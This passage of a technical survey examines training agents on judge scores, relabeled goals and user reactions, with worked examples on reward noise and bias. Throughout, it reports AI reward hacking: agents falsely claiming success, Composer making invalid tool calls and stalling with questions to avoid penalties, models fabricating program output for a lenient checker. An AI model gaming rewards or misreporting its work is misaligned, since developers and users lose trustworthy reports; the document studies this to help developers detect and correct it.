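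Xu and Gao then trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. To test what the models had learned, they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error and left the error where it was. The 1.5B model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the 8B model's by 31 to 36, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The trained judges had gotten their near-perfect scores mostly by spotting where the reasoning stopped.

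A second dataset, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, shows the same risk. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Accuracy on inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on real failures.

Training on natural failures is more promising. Rahman and colleagues used human-labeled runs to train Scout, a 4B judge that located the first mistake in a run better than much larger models did. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer-use tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. In this test, though, the agent could not adapt to Scout.

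### Training an agent against a judge

Once a judge's scores become the reward, training makes the agent more likely to do whatever the judge rates highly, including actions the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy can then fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

In an invented example, an agent attempts tasks that it can't complete. It admits failure in 90% of its attempts and falsely reports success in the other 10%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of the admitted failures and 60% of the false reports. In each round, the developer trains the agent to imitate the attempts that the judge passed.

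| Point in training | False reports | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 89.5% |
| After one round | 57% | 64% |
| After two rounds | 94% | 43% |

A developer who tested the judge only before training would think it was right almost 90% of the time. The effect would be weaker on tasks the agent can do than on tasks that are too hard for it, because a good judge passes real successes more often than false reports.

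Brown and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that even judges built to verify agents' work become less robust as a policy trains against them. Agents can also adapt to flawed scores quickly. In Fan and colleagues' shopping experiment, the agent began to avoid purchases after only three training updates, although the flaw there was in how the scores were centered, not in the judge.

Developers can limit the problem by regularly having people label a sample of the current agent's runs. In the example, this would reveal the fall from 89.5% to 64% after one round. Developers can then correct the judge or stop training.

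Checking claims against the environment deals with false reports more directly. If an agent says that finance approved a refund, a program can look up the refund's status. This is safer than leaving the check to the judge, since Brown and colleagues misled judges that had tools and often found the right evidence.

Keeping the real outcome in the reward also helps, because a false report then earns less than a real success. But if the agent never completes a task, the outcome is zero whether it admits the failure or hides it. Whether training reinforces admitting or hiding the failure then depends only on the judge's score, so fresh labels and checks against the environment matter most on these tasks. The recorded outcome can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues found runs that counted as solved even though the agent had made up its result.

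## Use on records of real work

Human labels and checks against the environment cost money, but users react to an agent's work for free. Developers already train on those reactions, and the best-documented commercial systems learn from signals such as whether the user accepts a change. Researchers have also had a model interpret what users say, though mostly with simulated users.

### What Cursor has reported

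Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

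so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Each suggestion is a single action with its own verdict, so there is no credit to divide among steps.

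Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can take many steps before the user responds. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described training it on those responses. They report an A/B test in which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These results are for the whole system, and they don't explain how they divide a reward among a run's steps or whether a model scores any of the steps.

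The same account describes two flaws that Composer learned to exploit. One was that Cursor discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor now counts those calls as negative examples. Hindsight relabeling could create a similar flaw in reward-based training. If the relabeled copy replaces the failed run instead of being added alongside it, the agent gets no penalty for missing the user's goal.

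Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in deployment than in a simulator, because real users notice when the work isn't done, but this argument applies only to faults that users can see.

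Cursor measures some results after the session too. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. A language model also reads users' replies to judge whether the users were satisfied. Cursor uses both measures to compare versions of the software around the model, and Heule and Katz don't describe either as a training reward.

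*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the published Cursor method closest to retrospective grading. A single call to a nonexistent tool barely affects the final reward in a run with hundreds of calls. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act on that turn as it would have with the hint. Cursor describes using this method in its reinforcement learning run, not on user logs, and gives no separate figure for how much it helped.

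Usage records can also enter training less directly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from developers working with agents. It doesn't mention outcome labels. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes using feedback and A/B tests to design evaluations and harder training problems.

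### Learning from the user's next message

A user's reply often explains what was wrong with the previous response. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn that reply into a score for every token:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is a token of the model's response, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. The model calculates the token's probability with and without that message. If a user asks for an email and then asks for it in a formal tone, words like "Hey" become less likely once the model has read the second message, so training makes the model less likely to use them. The method resembles RELACE but uses the user's next message in place of the final observation.

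The training data was 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chatbot logs, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. The 8B model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers automatically, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. When the training conversations were chosen at random instead, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score on a test of math and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

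Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained the 4B model to imitate all the logged responses. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas their method raised it to 46.1. Scoring responses after the fact can therefore beat copying them all. But copying them all differs from outcome-only training, because it also imitates the responses that users complained about. Some of the responses also came from older models weaker than the one being trained. The data were chats, so the results provide little evidence about long runs with tools.

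A reply can also be hard to generalize from. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for learning. Someone who wants a formal email to a client may still want casual emails to colleagues.

### From logged session to training update

OpenClaw-RL applies a similar idea to agents. Suppose an agent edits a settings file without opening it, and the user replies, "You should have checked the file first." The system of Wang and colleagues would process this as follows:

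1. The user's software sends each request to the server that runs the model, with a session identifier. The server marks the edit as a main-line turn, which it can train on. It leaves out side turns, such as requests to organize the agent's memory.
2. The user's reply arrives with the next request, and the server pairs it with the edit. After other actions, a tool's output takes the place of the reply.
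3. A judge model reads the edit and the reply and votes +1, −1 or 0. It votes several times, and the majority becomes the score, here −1.
4. The judge decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" would not. This one does, so the judge writes a short hint, such as "Open the file before editing it."
5. The system adds the hint to the original prompt, and the same model recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in its response. Tokens that the hint makes less likely get negative credit. If there are several candidate hints, the system picks the one that changes the model's likeliest tokens least, because hints that change them a lot can make training unstable.
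6. One update combines the −1 with the credit from the hint. Training starts after every 16 samples, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues built this for live use but tested it on school mathematics problems, with a language model playing the users. The users had preferences about style. A student, for example, didn't want bold text or numbered lists in homework answers. When three users shared a model, learning their preferences took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 using only the votes and 29.7 using only the hints. Two systems that stored notes instead of training the model took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, training took about as long as storing notes, at 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1.

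In separate benchmark tests, Wang and colleagues added the judge's step scores to a true outcome. Success rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent using tools on math problems and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one operating a desktop.

### When the user can't see the result

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a system that fine-tuned a small model each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In the customer-service test, the judge relied on how a simulated customer ended the conversation. The customer couldn't see the company's database, so it often thanked the agent for work that had failed.

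The judge generally interpreted the customers correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, training on the accepted conversations had lowered the 1.7B model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, possibly because three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks. With three copies of the model in each condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the success rate was 2% after training on accepted conversations and 35% after training on true successes.

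In a simulated shop where the user could see the result, one judge still mistook polite messages like "thank you so much for trying" for approval. Three of five copies of the agent learned from such messages on the first night, stopped buying anything, and never recovered. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five copies scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the agent learned from about two attempts a day instead of about 20. By day 60, those four copies had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

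The stricter judge also gave no weight to users moving on to their next request without comment, which Heule and Katz consider a strong sign that the agent did its job. Both choices can be reasonable. In an A/B test, polite or distracted users appear in both groups, so their misleading reactions largely cancel out. In training, each misleading reaction can lead the agent to imitate failed work.

### The missing comparison

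None of these accounts applies hindsight relabeling to real deployment runs. They also don't compare training on relabeled or graded data with outcome-only training on the same runs from real users, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere or be unpublished.

| System | Real users | Did a model score the work afterwards? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Yes | No, users accepted or rejected it | The previous Tab model |
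| Composer | Yes | Not stated | Another version, in an A/B test |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Yes, in chat logs | Yes, each token | The untrained model, and imitation |
| OpenClaw-RL | No | Yes, each turn | Parts of the method, stored notes, and outcome-only training on benchmarks |
| Kongsilp | No | Yes, each attempt | Training on true outcomes |

A developer with enough traffic could fill the gap by training two copies of a model on the same week's runs, one with step scores and one without, and comparing them in an A/B test.

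### What deployment logs add and leave out

Relabeling and grading both depend on knowing what the user wanted, which a later correction can reveal. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the login code" and the agent restructures it. The user then writes, "I only meant the debug messages." The developer can store the run as a failure at removing debug messages and as a success at restructuring the login code. But if the user had wanted the restructuring and then changed their mind, the agent did the original task correctly, and the failure label would be wrong.

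The correction also gives the judge information that the agent didn't have when it acted. The judge may then mark down the restructuring as an obvious misreading, even though the request allowed both meanings. Training on that score teaches the agent to guess the narrower meaning next time, when asking might be better. The judge should score the choice against the original request and use the correction only to decide which goal the run met.

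Logs often lack the evidence needed to check a hindsight goal. SWE-chat (2026), a public dataset of about 18,000 real coding-agent sessions, pairs each transcript with the project's version history, so a developer can recover the code that users committed. But users committed only 59.4% of the agents' code, and version histories don't usually record installed packages or the contents of a live database. If an agent claimed that its script had repaired 40 customer records, the developer might be able to read the script but not confirm the repair. Without saved evidence of the result, the safer hindsight goal is "write a script to repair the records."

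Logs also lack many users' reactions. In SWE-chat, 45.7% of the analyzed prompts to Claude Code contained a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, but satisfied users may leave without replying. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 selected WildChat conversations because they ended after a single response, leaving no next message to learn from. The last response in each remaining conversation also has no reply, even though it may be the one that solved the problem. Relabeling is less affected by missing reactions because it can work from what the agent did.

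Some information missing from the logs affects the training update rather than the labels. The WildChat responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the logs don't include those models' token probabilities. Without them, Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't correct exactly for training a different model on these responses, so they used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

### A code change reverted after a week

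In an invented example, a user asks an agent to make a sales report load faster. The agent finds a slow database query, changes the code to store each finished report for 24 hours, runs the existing tests, and tells the user that loading time has fallen from six seconds to one. The user accepts the change. A week later, a colleague reverts it because corrections to the sales figures don't appear until the next day.

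The table shows how each method would label the steps, assuming the agent had read code showing that staff can correct the figures at any time. The grades are invented.

| Step | Outcome-only: before → after | Relabeling: before → after | Grading: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the slow query | Credit → blame | Success at the request → success at the hindsight goal | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Stores reports for 24 hours | Credit → blame | Same | 0.8 → 0.2 |
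| Runs the existing tests | Credit → blame | Same | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| Reports the faster loading time | Credit → blame | Same | 0.8 → 0.4 |

Before the revert, the run counts as a success, so there is nothing to relabel. After it, a suitable hindsight goal is "Make the report load faster; the figures can be up to a day old." The log supports this goal if it contains the loading times from before and after the change. The relabeled run teaches the agent to store reports when the user allows old figures, which is harmless but rarely what users ask for. The developer should also keep the original run, labeled as a failure.

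A judge can score the useful search for the slow query separately from the bad decision that followed. It can also lower the score of the final message, which didn't warn the user about old figures. But the new scores should depend on why the colleague reverted the change. If the agent had no way to know that the figures could change, the decision to store reports should keep most of its 0.8. If the company retired the report, all four scores should stay as they were. If the revert came with no explanation, a judge that lowers the scores anyway may be showing outcome bias.

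By the time of the revert, training has probably used the first set of labels. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, and a new version every five hours would mean 33 newer versions in a week. Waiting a week before training would give better labels, but all the data would come from a much older policy. A developer can instead train on early reactions and use later reverts to correct the reward for similar changes. If users revert 5% of accepted changes overall but 40% of those that store old data, the developer can reduce the reward for accepting that kind of change, or give the judge both rates.

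## When added labels are worth their error

Added labels, such as a user's first reaction, a relabeled goal or a judge's score, can be wrong. Conclusions drawn from outcomes alone can be wrong too, because a few lucky runs can make a bad action look good. Added labels are worth using when they remove more error due to luck than they add, which depends on how much data the developer has.

### A worked example with two actions

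The numbers in this example are invented. An agent can take either of two actions at a certain decision, and it takes each in half of $N$ runs. Overall, 30% of the runs succeed. The developer estimates how much better one action is by subtracting the other's success rate from its own.

A single outcome has a variance of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Each success rate is an average over $N/2$ runs, so its variance is $0.42/N$, and the difference between the two rates has a variance of $0.84/N$. If one action is really 5 percentage points better, the standard error must fall to 2.5 points for that difference to be two standard errors from zero. This takes $0.84/0.025^2 = 1{,}344$ runs. Even with that many runs, the estimated difference would fall short of two standard errors half the time. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 2,600 runs.

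Only runs that reach this particular decision count. A developer with 10,000 runs spread evenly over fifty kinds of request has 200 for each.

Suppose nobody records the outcomes, and a judge decides whether each run succeeded. If the judge mislabels a random share $e$ of both successes and failures, the measured difference shrinks to $(1-2e)$ times the true 5 points. The developer then needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many runs.

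| Judge's random error rate | Part of the difference that remains | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,344 |
| 10% | 80% | 2,100 (1.6 times as many) |
| 20% | 60% | 3,733 (2.8 times) |
| 30% | 40% | 8,400 (6.3 times) |

The true figures are slightly higher, because wrong verdicts also make the labels more variable. But enough data can make up for random errors.

More data doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose the judge scores each action by its estimated probability of success, and the scores misstate the difference between the two actions by $b = 0.03$, or 3 percentage points. The scores vary less than outcomes do because they can fall between 0 and 1, so the variance of the judge's estimate is $0.20/N$. The expected squared error is $0.0009 + 0.20/N$ for the judge and $0.84/N$ for the outcomes. The two are equal at about 711 runs.

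| Runs through the decision | Typical error, outcomes only | Typical error, judge only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 points | 5.4 points |
| 300 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 711 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,344 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The break-even point falls from 6,400 runs to 64 when the bias rises from 1 point to 10 points.

The direction of the bias also matters if the developer only wants to know which action is better. With 200 runs, outcomes alone identify the better action 78% of the time. The judge's scores identify it 99% of the time if the bias favors that action, and 74% of the time if the bias favors the other one. If the bias against the better action is larger than 5 points, collecting more scores only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

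When success is rare, it takes many more runs to show that an action doubles the success rate. By the two-standard-error test, 84 runs are enough to detect an increase from 20% to 40%, but an increase from 1.3% to 2.7% takes about 1,760. A judge that estimates the chance of success with a 3-point bias can't help detect the smaller increase, because its bias is more than twice as large as the increase itself. It could still help by scoring something more common, such as whether the agent found the right file. If an action raises that rate from 20% to 40%, a 3-point bias hardly matters, though the developer is then assuming that finding the file leads to success.

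### Two kinds of outcome bias

A judge that adds a bonus to every step of a successful run still favors the better action, as in the refund example, but the bonus makes its grades depend on luck in the outcomes again. In the worked example, an unbiased judge needs 320 runs to show the 5-point difference. A judge that counts the outcome as much as its assessment of the action needs 416, and one that counts the outcome three times as much needs 776. A small bonus reduces the number to about 260, because the outcome is real evidence. Liu and colleagues' question about whether the run will succeed, asked with the whole run visible, is close to the extreme case in which only the outcome counts.

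Penalizing a conspicuous step that didn't cause the failure is worse. Suppose that runs succeed 32.5% of the time when the agent asks a customer to confirm the order number, and 27.5% when it doesn't. Customers often complain about the question, and the judge takes 0.2 off the score in half of the failed runs where the agent asked it. The average deduction across all runs with the question is $0.675 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.0675$, which turns a 5-point advantage into a 1.75-point disadvantage. Training on these scores would teach the agent to stop asking. The judges tested by Shen and colleagues may make a similar mistake when they attribute losses to code edits that came after them.

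### Experiments with random errors

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or programming, where a reliable check exists and researchers can corrupt it on purpose. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO should do when the check makes random errors. The useful part of the signal is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

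where a false positive is a wrong answer that passes and a false negative is a correct answer that fails. With equal error rates this is the $1-2e$ of the worked example. In their theory, training with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with perfect rewards, only more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Tests on Python programming showed the predicted change of direction at zero.

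However, real training stops long before the eventual result is reached. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that, at $J = 0.3$, the models in that experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8B model on 374 short programming problems and reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. This flips the sign of those groups' advantages, so at a reversal rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. Late in training, scores stayed within 1 point of the score without reversals at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences. At 20%, the true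 effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 with clean rewards, though there were only two training runs with individual reversals.

If a grader wrongly marks all eight failures in a group as successes, the rewards are equal and the advantages are still zero. If instead each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 57% of all-fail groups of eight will contain at least one false success. When there is only one, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about +2.6. These errors average out eventually, but on hard tasks they may make up most of what the agent trains on.

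Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that read the code. The model scored 0.871 after training with a 30B judge but only 0.704 with a 4B judge. It scored 0.487 before training.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still mostly calculated correctly, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

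Few answers contained "python" at first, so the checker's initial error rate ($b$ in the worked example) was low and didn't reveal the problem. The rate grew because training rewarded the behavior that caused the errors. A checker that accepted nearly correct numbers had a similar problem. By about step 50, it was passing almost every wrong answer, and the model had little left to learn from.

Rejecting correct answers did less harm, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that switched to Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

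Errors can also do lasting damage without the model exploiting them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers in a mathematics dataset with wrong answers that a model of the same kind had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also found and corrected errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

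Earlier studies had reported that training could succeed even when every answer was wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct. Their result is a reason for caution when agents grade themselves, because a judge with the agent's misconceptions will approve the mistakes the agent tends to make.

A judge's accuracy therefore predicts little unless the developer also knows what kind of errors the judge makes. Gupta and Joshi's review cites a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Random, symmetric errors at 81% accuracy would leave 62% of the signal and only slow the learning, so those judges' errors were probably not random. In another study in the review, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

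Almost all of this evidence comes from short tasks, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no evidence on how errors in checking long agent runs affect training. AgentHER kept about half of its gain with 15% label noise, which suggests that relabeled agent runs can tolerate errors too, though the noise was not the only thing that changed.

### Are step labels needed at all?

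*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that, on math problems, models trained on step labels were better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than models trained on final results, at every amount of data tested. This seemed to show that final results contain too little information.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that for stored runs this isn't true in general. If the total reward of a run is the sum of unseen rewards for its steps, a model can be fitted to the totals and used to fill in the steps. The error of the resulting estimate of a policy's value is at most proportional to

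$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per run, $n$ is the number of runs, and $C$ measures how rarely the records contain the actions the new policy would take. For a policy that always files the refund form, when the old agent filed it in 10% of runs, $C$ is at least 10.

Jia and colleagues conclude that step labels have no large statistical advantage, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors grow with the length of a run and can still be large. Under the paper's bound, a developer would need 64 times as many runs to keep the same guarantee when each run is four times as long. The bound is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be much lower. The theorem also assumes that the records describe each situation completely, which logs of real work seldom do.

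When an agent has to find good actions by trial and error, learning from outcomes can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which this gap grows exponentially as the problem gets more complex. Real tasks may not resemble this problem, but it shows that outcomes are not always enough.

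Jia and colleagues also found that an action's advantage is safe to use as a step reward, because the advantages along a run add up, on average, to the improvement over the old policy. Rewarding each action with its Q-value, the chance of success after taking it, can lead to a worse policy. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success could collect 0.9 for each harmless extra step it takes before finishing.

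If the scores only approximate the advantages, the loss in performance is at most about $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the scores' typical error. With errors of 3 percentage points and runs of five steps, this limit is 30 points even ignoring $C$. With forty steps it is over 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Small errors in step scores can add up over a long run, but they may not.

A judge trained only to predict outcomes may also learn to check the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the judge's reasoning must contain information about the steps if its predictions are accurate, it has no shortcut to the answer, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right. The last condition fails in a refund run where finance might approve or refuse the refund by chance.

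### Adding scores to the outcome

A developer who has both outcomes and scores can combine them. In the worked example, the best weight for each estimate is inversely proportional to its expected squared error. With 100 runs, the judge's estimate should get 74% of the weight. With 711 runs it should get half, and the combined estimate is then as accurate as outcomes alone from twice as many runs. With 5,000 runs it should get 15%. A fixed weight, like the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used, can therefore be too low with few runs and too high with many. These figures assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to those in the outcomes. If the judge is shown the result, its scores reflect some of the same luck, so adding them helps less.

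Scores also need to be centered by subtracting an average. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favor longer runs or delay finishing. If a judge gives every step about 0.6 and training adds up the scores, a forty-step run earns four times as much as a ten-step run that does the same work. The average must also come from comparable steps, as shown by Fan and colleagues' agent, which stopped buying things.

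If a judge's error rates are known, its verdicts can be corrected. Suppose a judge passes 80% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, so $J = 0.6$. If it passes 38% of all runs, the true success rate is $(0.38 - 0.20)/0.6 = 30\%$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labeled sample and applies a similar correction during training. On one set of programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5%, but another's only from 8.6% to 8.7%. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. However, such corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the run succeeded. A related method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers even when given the true error rates.

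Real outcomes can also limit the harm done by a flawed judge. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker in one of every ten training steps was enough to delay progress that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker in every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger word.

Another option is to use the judge only where outcomes give no training signal. In one study in the review, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when its only reward came from a model trained to score reasoning steps. This drop didn't occur when training used those scores only for groups in which every attempt had failed. Such groups are probably the safest place to start for agents on hard tasks, because they give GRPO no signal that a judge's scores could distort.

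### Dividing up a fixed reward

A developer can divide the outcome reward among a run's steps instead of adding to it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved in *RUDDER* (2018) that even a bad division doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the shares in each run add up to the original reward. Their method trains a network to predict the final reward from the run so far, and gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward.

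With perfect predictions, the refund agent's approved runs would look like this:

| Event | Files the form | Guesses the code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval at the start | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Change when the agent acts | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Change when finance approves | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lucky guess loses credit, and the luck appears separately as +0.70 when finance replies. RUDDER adds this 0.70 to the credit for the agent's next action, such as writing to the customer. But every action available at that point gets the same 0.70, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

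But training usually credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so the guess would get $-0.06 + 0.70 = +0.64$, the same as in outcome-only training. To benefit from dividing the reward, the developer has to train each action only on its own share, which is correct only if the predictions are. The guarantee that holds even when predictions are bad applies to the total, not to the individual shares. DRACO also divides a fixed amount among the steps of a run, but it trains each step on its own share, so a wrong division can still mislead the agent.

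Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered dividing the reward with methods that look at later parts of the run. They preferred to base the shares on changes in prediction, because shares based on later events tend to vary more. Their method, RUDDER, learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and improved scores on Atari games. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, including one that gives every step an equal share.

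### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress have a history of going wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts two well-known cases. A simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving toward a goal, rode in small circles and never reached it. A soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, stood next to it and vibrated.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the change:

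$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The cyclist now loses as much by riding away as it gains by riding back. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment. If a run ends, its final potential must be zero. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by stopping in a situation with a high potential.

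The potential can be completely wrong without changing which action is better. Suppose a judge gives a guessed account code an 80% chance of approval and a completed form only 50%, both from a starting potential of 0.36. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping adds 0.44 to the reward for guessing, then subtracts 0.80 when the run ends. For the completed form, it adds 0.14 and then subtracts 0.50. Both total −0.36, so the judge's mistake cancels out. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property to use a model's scores for images of the current situation.

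By contrast, if a language model's scores are added directly as rewards, errors in them can change the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) therefore recommends using the potential form or explaining why another form is needed.

In plain GRPO, though, this protection also means the scores have no effect. Every attempt in a group starts from the same situation, so shaping changes each attempt's total by the same −0.36, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping is useful for methods that learn from each step separately, such as Q-learning.

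The guarantee also doesn't directly cover retrospective grades. Forbes and colleagues extend it to very general scores but require that a score not depend on the agent's future actions. A judge that has seen the whole run breaks this rule, because even the starting potential it assigns can differ between runs. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and the judge gives its runs an average starting potential of 0.9. Another succeeds 50% of the time and gets an average of 0.5. After shaping, the first is worth $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ and the second is worth 0, so training would push the agent toward the worse policy.

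One way to avoid this problem is to train a second model to predict the retrospective grades from only the part of the run before each step. Its predictions don't depend on what happens later, so they can serve as potentials. They will lose some of the hindsight information in the grades, but they will also be less affected by luck because they average over many different endings.

### How to test a judge

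None of these methods tells a developer how biased a particular judge is. The developer can find out in three stages:

1. **Hold out real outcomes.** The developer sets aside runs with reliable outcomes and doesn't use them to train the agent or adjust the judge. For each common decision, they compare the difference in the judge's scores with the difference in success rates.
2. **Regrade a sample blind.** People, or a stronger judge, score some of the same steps without seeing the result or the original scores. Some of these runs should come from the current agent, since a judge's errors change during training.
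3. **Compare trained agents at equal cost.** One agent trains with the judge's scores and another without them, and the second gets extra runs worth whatever the judge cost.

The first stage can only detect large biases. Measuring the bias for a single decision takes about as many outcomes as settling that decision without a judge. A developer can pool many decisions, but in the worked example, even 10,000 runs spread over fifty decisions wouldn't distinguish a typical bias of 3 points from none, though they would clearly reveal one of 10 points.

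The second stage gives more information per run. If 140 of 200 regraded runs failed, a false-positive rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If a step's blind scores are much lower than its original scores in successful runs and much higher in failed runs, the result is probably influencing the judge.

The developer should also record the judge's version, its full responses, and whether the software could read each score. Yang and colleagues couldn't properly interpret their experiment on debates between judges, because unreadable answers had counted as votes for the first option and nobody had logged how often this happened. They also found that changing the judge can change the scores for the same work, so scores from before and after an upgrade aren't directly comparable.

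The final comparison measures what the developer wants to know, but it also needs a lot of data. At a 30% success rate, showing a 5-point difference between two agents takes about 1,344 test runs, and a 3-point difference takes about 3,700. Each agent should also be trained more than once, because two training runs with identical settings can differ by several points.

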